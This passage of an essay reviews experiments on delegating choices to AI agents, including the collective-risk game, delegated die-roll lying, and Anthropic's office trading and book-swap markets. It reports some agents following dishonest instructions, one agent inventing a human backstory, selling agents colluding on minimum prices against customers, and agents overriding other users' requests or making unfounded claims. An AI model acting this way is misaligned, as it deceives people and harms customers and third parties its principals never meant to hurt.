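Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested such a game. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what she has left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. If each player gives 2 units a round, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps only 4 on average. But a player does best if she gives nothing and the others still reach the target, because she then keeps all 40.

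| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people chose from five types | 13 of 15 |
| Agents that people adjusted themselves | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

The five types included agents that always gave the same amount, one that gave when others fell short, and one that gave when others did their part. The researchers labelled them only with letters, so people couldn't choose one for its friendly name. Agents that never gave were unpopular, making up only 8% of those that people adjusted themselves. Of these adjusted agents, 31% always gave 2 and 41% mainly made up for what others failed to give.

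Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device. Someone playing in person may intend to give her share but stop, out of anger or fear of being exploited, when another player gives nothing. If she has delegated to an agent, it continues with her plan.

The evidence is limited, however. The all-human groups came from an earlier study, and the pandemic cut the new study short. Overall, 20 of the 23 groups of agents reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 groups of people. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in six.

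A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), had less favourable results. Its 460 participants played online in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if they missed it. Some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4. After the first game, the researchers announced an unexpected second game and let participants reprogram their agents.

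With three choices, the groups with agents gave more than the groups playing in person but were no more likely to reach the target. With five choices, the two kinds of group gave about the same amount, but only about half of the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups playing in person. Over both versions of the first game, 42 of 71 groups with agents reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 groups playing in person.

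An average can hide this kind of failure. If one group gives 60 and another gives 100, their average is exactly 80, but only the second group has reached the target. People who played the game themselves could see the total after each round and make up a shortfall. People who used agents had to foresee a shortfall, because they couldn't step in during a game. They could only set the agent in advance to respond to what others gave and to switch strategy at a chosen total. So a group may miss the target even though every member wanted to reach it and every agent did what its user had specified.

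People with agents raised their contributions after a failed game, while groups playing in person that had failed gave less in the second game than those that had succeeded. The comparison between in-person groups is weak because only seven of them had failed. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people with agents may treat a low contribution as a programming mistake rather than selfishness, or that they decide in a "cold" state of mind instead of reacting in a "hot" one.

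### Delegating a lie

Cooperating in these games meant giving up money for other players. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, looked at lying for money. Participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die, so they had an incentive to lie. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to tell a machine how to report the rolls, using one of three interfaces:

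- **Rules.** The participant specified what the machine should report for each number rolled. About 75% were honest.
- **Examples.** She chose a set of past reports for the machine to learn from, which could be honest or dishonest. Honesty was lower than with rules but higher than with goals.
- **Goals.** She set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit. Only 12% to 16% were honest.

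People cheated more when the interface let them give less explicit instructions. They could turn a dial towards profit without thinking about how the machine would earn it, whereas writing a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" required them to spell out the lie. The effect was similar whether people had to delegate or chose to.

Experiments with human intermediaries have had similar results. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe one in which people deciding how much money to share tended to hire the agent who gave away the least. In another, people who would have been generous when choosing directly were less generous when they had the option of delegating. The principals could keep the money and feel less responsible for the decision. De Melo and colleagues mention that customers are less angry when a drug company raises prices through an intermediary than when it raises them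 itself.

A human intermediary can refuse a dishonest instruction. When Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language, machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest ones. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

A vague interface can't be the only reason these results differ from de Melo's, because even people who wrote exact rules were less honest than those who reported their own rolls. One reason may be that people who report ten rolls themselves have to decide to lie each time, while writing a rule takes only one decision. Another may be that a selfish offer in the ultimatum game takes tickets from another player, while a false die report takes money from the researchers. Both explanations are guesses, because no experiment described here used both tasks with the same interface.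 But people who set the profit dial also decided in advance, so planning ahead doesn't always lead people to act on their better principles.

### Skill in giving instructions

Two people who want the same thing may get different results because one of them instructs her agent better. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that then bargained with one another. The outcomes varied with who had written the instructions, and the writers' characteristics, such as personality, helped predict the outcomes. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's aims "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality. How much this ability matters probably depends on the setting, since bargaining instructions had little effect in a market that Anthropic ran among its office staff.

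This makes it harder to treat a difference between Ana and her agent as a change in what she wants. If Ben's instructions earn him ten pounds more than Ana's earn her, he may care more about money or may write clearer instructions. Terrucha and colleagues' groups had a similar problem, because many people aimed for the right total and missed it.

A person who knows exactly what she wants can still get the wrong result if her instructions leave the agent too much to work out. In *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), five language models chose working hours for imaginary workers. When each option came with a score for how good it was for the worker, models told to serve her faithfully chose the highest score every time. When the instructions gave a formula instead of the scores, the models' rankings agreed with the formula much less.

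### Which choice is hers

An agent may follow Ana's instructions and still do something she would not have done in person. Delegation may have distorted her preference by hiding the consequences or making her feel less responsible. Alternatively, planning ahead may have revealed a more considered preference, which she would have abandoned under pressure.

De Melo's third experiment supports the second reading for unfair offers, because people who planned without an agent made nearly the same choices as those who used one. Köbis's goal-dial results support the first reading. Far fewer people were willing to lie when they had to write the lie down, which suggests that many of those who turned the dial avoided thinking about whether to lie. The shared-target games are harder to classify, because imprecise instructions caused part of the difference.

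Neither result shows which choice people would endorse. A stricter rule isn't necessarily better considered, since someone who decides in advance to refuse two tickets may be following a principle she holds or may not have imagined going home with nothing. Most participants in the 2022 shared-target experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time. They may have liked what their agents did and still missed being in control, but their preference is at least a reason not to assume that people regard the delegated choice as their own.

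An experiment could separate the two readings by varying three things independently:

- whether people decide in advance or at the moment of choice
- whether they act themselves or through an agent
- whether they specify each action or only a goal

De Melo and colleagues compared three of the four combinations of planning ahead and using a machine. They did not test an agent that asks its principal at the moment of choice and carries out her answer. People with such an agent should behave as they do in person if planning alone causes the difference, and as people with programmed agents do if using a machine causes it. For the die-rolling task, the researchers would also need people who plan their own reports in advance without a machine, and people who give only a goal to a human assistant.

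The experimenters would then privately show each participant her choices in person and through the agent, with the consequences of both but no labels, and let her decide which one counts for payment. Suppose she had set the dial to profit and the agent made false reports. If she withdraws the reports once she sees them written out, the vague goal had led her to a choice she doesn't endorse. If she keeps them, she was willing to cheat all along, and the dial only made it easier. She decides in private because people might otherwise reject a selfish choice to look good.

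The researchers should ask some participants again a week later and others in the middle of a new game. Every Sunday, Ana might stand by her ban on afternoon meetings, and every Thursday she might regret it. She may then have no settled preference for either choice to reveal, as with preferences that people form while deliberating. Her agent would need a different instruction, about whether she may overrule on Thursday what she decided on Sunday.

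## What happened when AI agents traded for people

In most of the delegation experiments, the researchers set the value of each outcome. Someone who sends an agent to buy a bicycle, by contrast, has to explain what she wants, and she gets whatever deal her agent can reach with the seller's agent. Anthropic has run two markets of this kind, in which its employees traded real belongings through agents.

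### A week of trading in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in second-hand goods that the company held in its San Francisco office in December 2025 with 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

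The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program called on them in random order, and each could then advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language, without a set procedure. Once trading began, they could not consult the people they represented, even before agreeing on a final price. Anthropic says it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way outside an experiment.

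The company ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants didn't find out which until they had answered a survey about all four. There, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

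### What a stronger model was worth

With four parallel markets, the researchers could compare how the same person did, or what the same item sold for, under different models:

| | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
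| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the increase in the chance of a sale is narrowly short of significant.

A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus also got $65 for a lab-grown ruby, after asking $60 and letting several buyers bid against one another. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and came down to $35. Most differences were much smaller, but half of all items sold for $12 or less, so two or three dollars was a noticeable share of the price.

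Anthropic warns that the price estimates may overstate the model's effect because the deals were not randomly assigned. An Opus agent may have found more eager buyers as well as bargained better with them. The seller benefits in either case, but the explanation for the advantage differs.

However, much of the advantage came at someone else's expense, since each extra dollar for a seller is a dollar less for a buyer. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two estimated effects nearly cancel out, leaving the price about 23 cents higher. Additional deals could benefit both sides, but the real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the other three, which averaged about 199. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single market and one of the other three was also all-Opus, but there is no sign that stronger models increased the total number of deals. People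 might therefore pay for stronger agents mainly to avoid losing out to one another, like the owners who each gave their agent a sales bonus.

### What people noticed

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 0.22 points higher for Opus's deals, but the difference was not significant. Participants also ranked the full sets of purchases and sales their agents had made in the four markets. Of the 28 participants who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's set and 11 preferred Haiku's.

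Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice. This is plausible because if the owner of the ruby sees only that it sold for $35, she can't know that another agent would have got $65. She might call both prices fair, since a fairness rating measures whether a price seems reasonable, not whether a better agent would have improved on it. The ratings also cover only completed deals, so the two extra deals that a Haiku user missed could not lower Haiku's average.

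The fairness scale may also hide differences. If it ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, an agent that charged too much when selling and paid too little when buying could still average 4.

The rankings are a better test because they cover everything an agent did, and participants could compare the results side by side, which Ana could never do with her own agent. But with only 28 participants, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant. If 61% of people in general preferred the stronger model's results, as 17 of these 28 did, only about one in six surveys of this size would find a significant preference. The study therefore shows only that any preference for the stronger model was too weak for a small survey to confirm, and people may still be able to tell the difference.

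Some participants may also have noticed the prices and not minded. If Haiku found Ana a lamp she loves and Opus saved her six dollars on things she likes less, she could reasonably prefer Haiku's results. The researchers measured an agent's advantage in deals and dollars, but participants could base their rankings on anything they cared about.

When people can't tell a good agent from a poor one, competition between the companies that sell agents won't do much to protect them. 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this one, but customers who can't see what they are losing have little reason to switch to a better agent. They would need someone else to test the agents, for example by running the same sale several times with different models, as this experiment did.

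The gap could also widen existing inequalities. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian summary of the Financial Times report on Anthropic and law firms, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School says agents could negotiate skillfully for people who could never afford to hire a professional. But she says negotiations will become more unequal if mostly wealthy people have access to the strongest models.

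### Instructions to bargain hard

Participants asked their agents to bargain in very different styles. One wanted his to be nice, because he would be trading with colleagues and didn't want to seem like a haggler. Another told his to negotiate hard and start with low offers. A third asked his to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so through every sale.

The researchers had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. These people's agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and they didn't pay less when buying. They sold items for about $6 more, but the people they represented had named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not significant.

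The adjustment makes sense if these people had more valuable things to sell. But if some of them asked high prices as a way of bargaining hard, the adjustment removed part of the effect it was meant to isolate. The participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked their agents to be aggressive may have differed from the others in ways that the analysis missed. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with the study by Imas and colleagues, in which bargaining outcomes depended on who wrote the instructions.

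### The second snowboard

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The researchers found it uncanny that Claude had modeled his tastes so accurately from a short interview, though they admitted that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same snowboard twice.

The agent predicted his taste correctly, since he had once picked the same board himself, but it failed to serve his needs because a second board is much less useful to someone who already has one. A survey-based twin that named this board as his favourite would still be scored as correct. More data of the same kind might make the problem worse, because a proxy trained on his past purchases would have even stronger evidence that he buys boards like this.

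A request usually leaves out most of what the person needs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent told "buy me new shoes". A reasonable person would understand that size, price and delivery date also matter, but an agent may take the instruction literally. Similarly, someone who says he likes snowboarding probably assumes that his agent won't buy gear he already owns.

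Asking "Do you already own one?" would have prevented the purchase. That question is clearly worth asking before spending a large part of someone's budget, but the agents were not allowed to consult people during trading. This rule also meant that nobody could correct an agent that had started to make things up. When one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, the agent that replied claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The dog's day out went ahead and caused no harm, but a similar invention about the condition of a bicycle would have misled the buyer, to whom a proxy may also owe some honesty.

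### The book exchange

Anthropic's second market, Project Swap, was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and the aim was for everyone to go home with one they would enjoy. The agents had only a five-minute chat to work from. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check directly how accurately the agents represented their tastes.

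The agents agreed with their people on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Guessing would match 22 or 23, so the agents were roughly a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. An agent choosing between two of the ten books would pick the one its person ranked lower almost four times in ten.

Many of those mistakes may have been harmless, because a person has to put even books she likes equally in some order. But part of the agents' success, as with survey-based twins, could have come from knowing which books most readers enjoy.

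A participant can end up with a poor book because her agent misunderstood her taste or because it traded badly. Suppose the best swaps based on everyone's real tastes would get Ana a book she scores at 9 out of 10, the best swaps based on the agents' understanding of those tastes would get her a 6, and her agent comes back with a 5. Ana has lost three points to missing information and one to poor trading. Adding up these losses across all participants would show which problem was larger.

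Anthropic found that missing information caused most of the loss in the book exchange. In delegation game terms, this was mostly a shortage of alignment, not capability. A better negotiator can't fix it and may make it worse, because it is more likely to get a book its person doesn't want. A longer conversation might help, as might a quick question once a particular swap is on offer, when the agent can ask about a specific book instead of general reading habits.

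The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. The evidence on instructions is stronger than in Project Deal because the researchers varied them, so the comparison doesn't depend on which kinds of people ask for a tough agent.

Instructions still had some effect. The Insider reports that agents told to be as tough as possible got slightly better results, while more cooperative ones sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that everyone would get a book. Project Deal may have been too small to detect a benefit of this size. The cooperative agents served the purpose of the event, but each time they accepted a worse swap, somebody missed out on a better book. The employee who wanted his colleagues to think him nice would probably have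 approved, but someone who had come for a particular novel might not have. Her agent would have given weight to other people's wishes on her behalf without knowing whether she cared about them.

### How far the results carry

In both markets, a developer tested its own models on its own staff. People who work at Anthropic probably know better than most how to explain themselves to Claude, so other users might get less out of a five-minute chat. Project Deal's participants also volunteered, and Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected group. Eight of the 69 didn't start the survey and another nine didn't finish it. If these people had lost interest or been disappointed, the satisfaction figures are too high. Anthropic did publish results that reflect badly on its agents, such as the second snowboard. But the finding that its larger model gets better deals could help the company,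 which charges more for that model.

The stakes were low because participants were either spending money the company had given them, mostly on items that cost a few dollars, or swapping a book they had already decided to part with. Someone whose agent is negotiating a salary or a flat would care far more about a 10% difference and would probably check the result more closely.

The participants were also coworkers who would see one another afterwards, which gave them a reason to describe their goods honestly and to want friendly deals. This may explain some of the high satisfaction. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and it expects agents to face very different incentives when they deal with companies. For example, sellers might write listings to catch an agent's attention, much as websites now compete for human attention.

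### Markets with simulated customers

Simulations can include the businesses that were missing from the office markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for competing companies. In one example, a customer wants a restaurant that serves empanadas and agua fresca and has free parking. At the start, her agent doesn't know which restaurants can meet the request or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents don't know her budget or preferences. Her agent searches the market, asks several restaurants about their menus and parking, receives proposals and pays for one.

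The researchers expect such markets to help people because agents can easily ask questions. A business's website may not list every version of what it sells, and few customers will call ten restaurants to ask about parking, but an agent can message all ten.

In the experiments, the leading models of the time came close to the best possible combined result for customers and businesses, but only when the search system worked ideally. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. Suppose Ana's agent asks three restaurants for the same meal. The first offers it for $30 and the agent pays, although an offer of $24 would have arrived a minute later. Ana never learns about the cheaper offer. If most customers' agents behave like this, restaurants will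 do better by replying faster than by improving their food or prices.

Because the customers, restaurants and contractors in this study were all invented, Bansal and colleagues could calculate exactly how good each purchase was for the customer, which nobody could do for the office markets. But a simulated customer wants only what her description contains and can't turn out to own the item already, so the study can't reveal the kind of misunderstanding that caused most of the losses in the book exchange. It is still good evidence about how agents search and choose, although its models are about a year old and newer ones may be less inclined to take the first offer.

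An agent's quality could matter more when its counterparts are dishonest than it did among colleagues. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could work out who was lying from contradictions between overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. A buyer's agent has to judge sellers' claims in much the same way, although the test did not involve bargaining.

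In another of the company's simulations, the agents served the sellers they represented well at the customers' expense. Three to eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

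These agents were good proxies if judged only by what they earned for the sellers. They avoided the trap in which Ana's and Ben's agents each blocked their calendars and both did badly, but customers paid more as a result. In many countries, sellers who agreed on minimum prices in person would be breaking the law, and a seller might be horrified to learn that her agent had made such an agreement. The harm would be hard for a buyer to see. If Ana's agent got the same quote from eight sellers, she could easily mistake it for the market price.

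People who only need to share something can also do worse with separate agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four everyday situations where simulated users had to share resources, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unfounded claims about other people.

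Fickinger and colleagues showed that people whose interests conflict have a reason to mislead a shared agent. Separate agents may be easier to improve than the comparison suggests. Paliskara and colleagues found that naming a team leader and stating the priorities clearly helped when the budget was shared. For group food orders, stopping agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more of the failed orders than rerunning those orders did.
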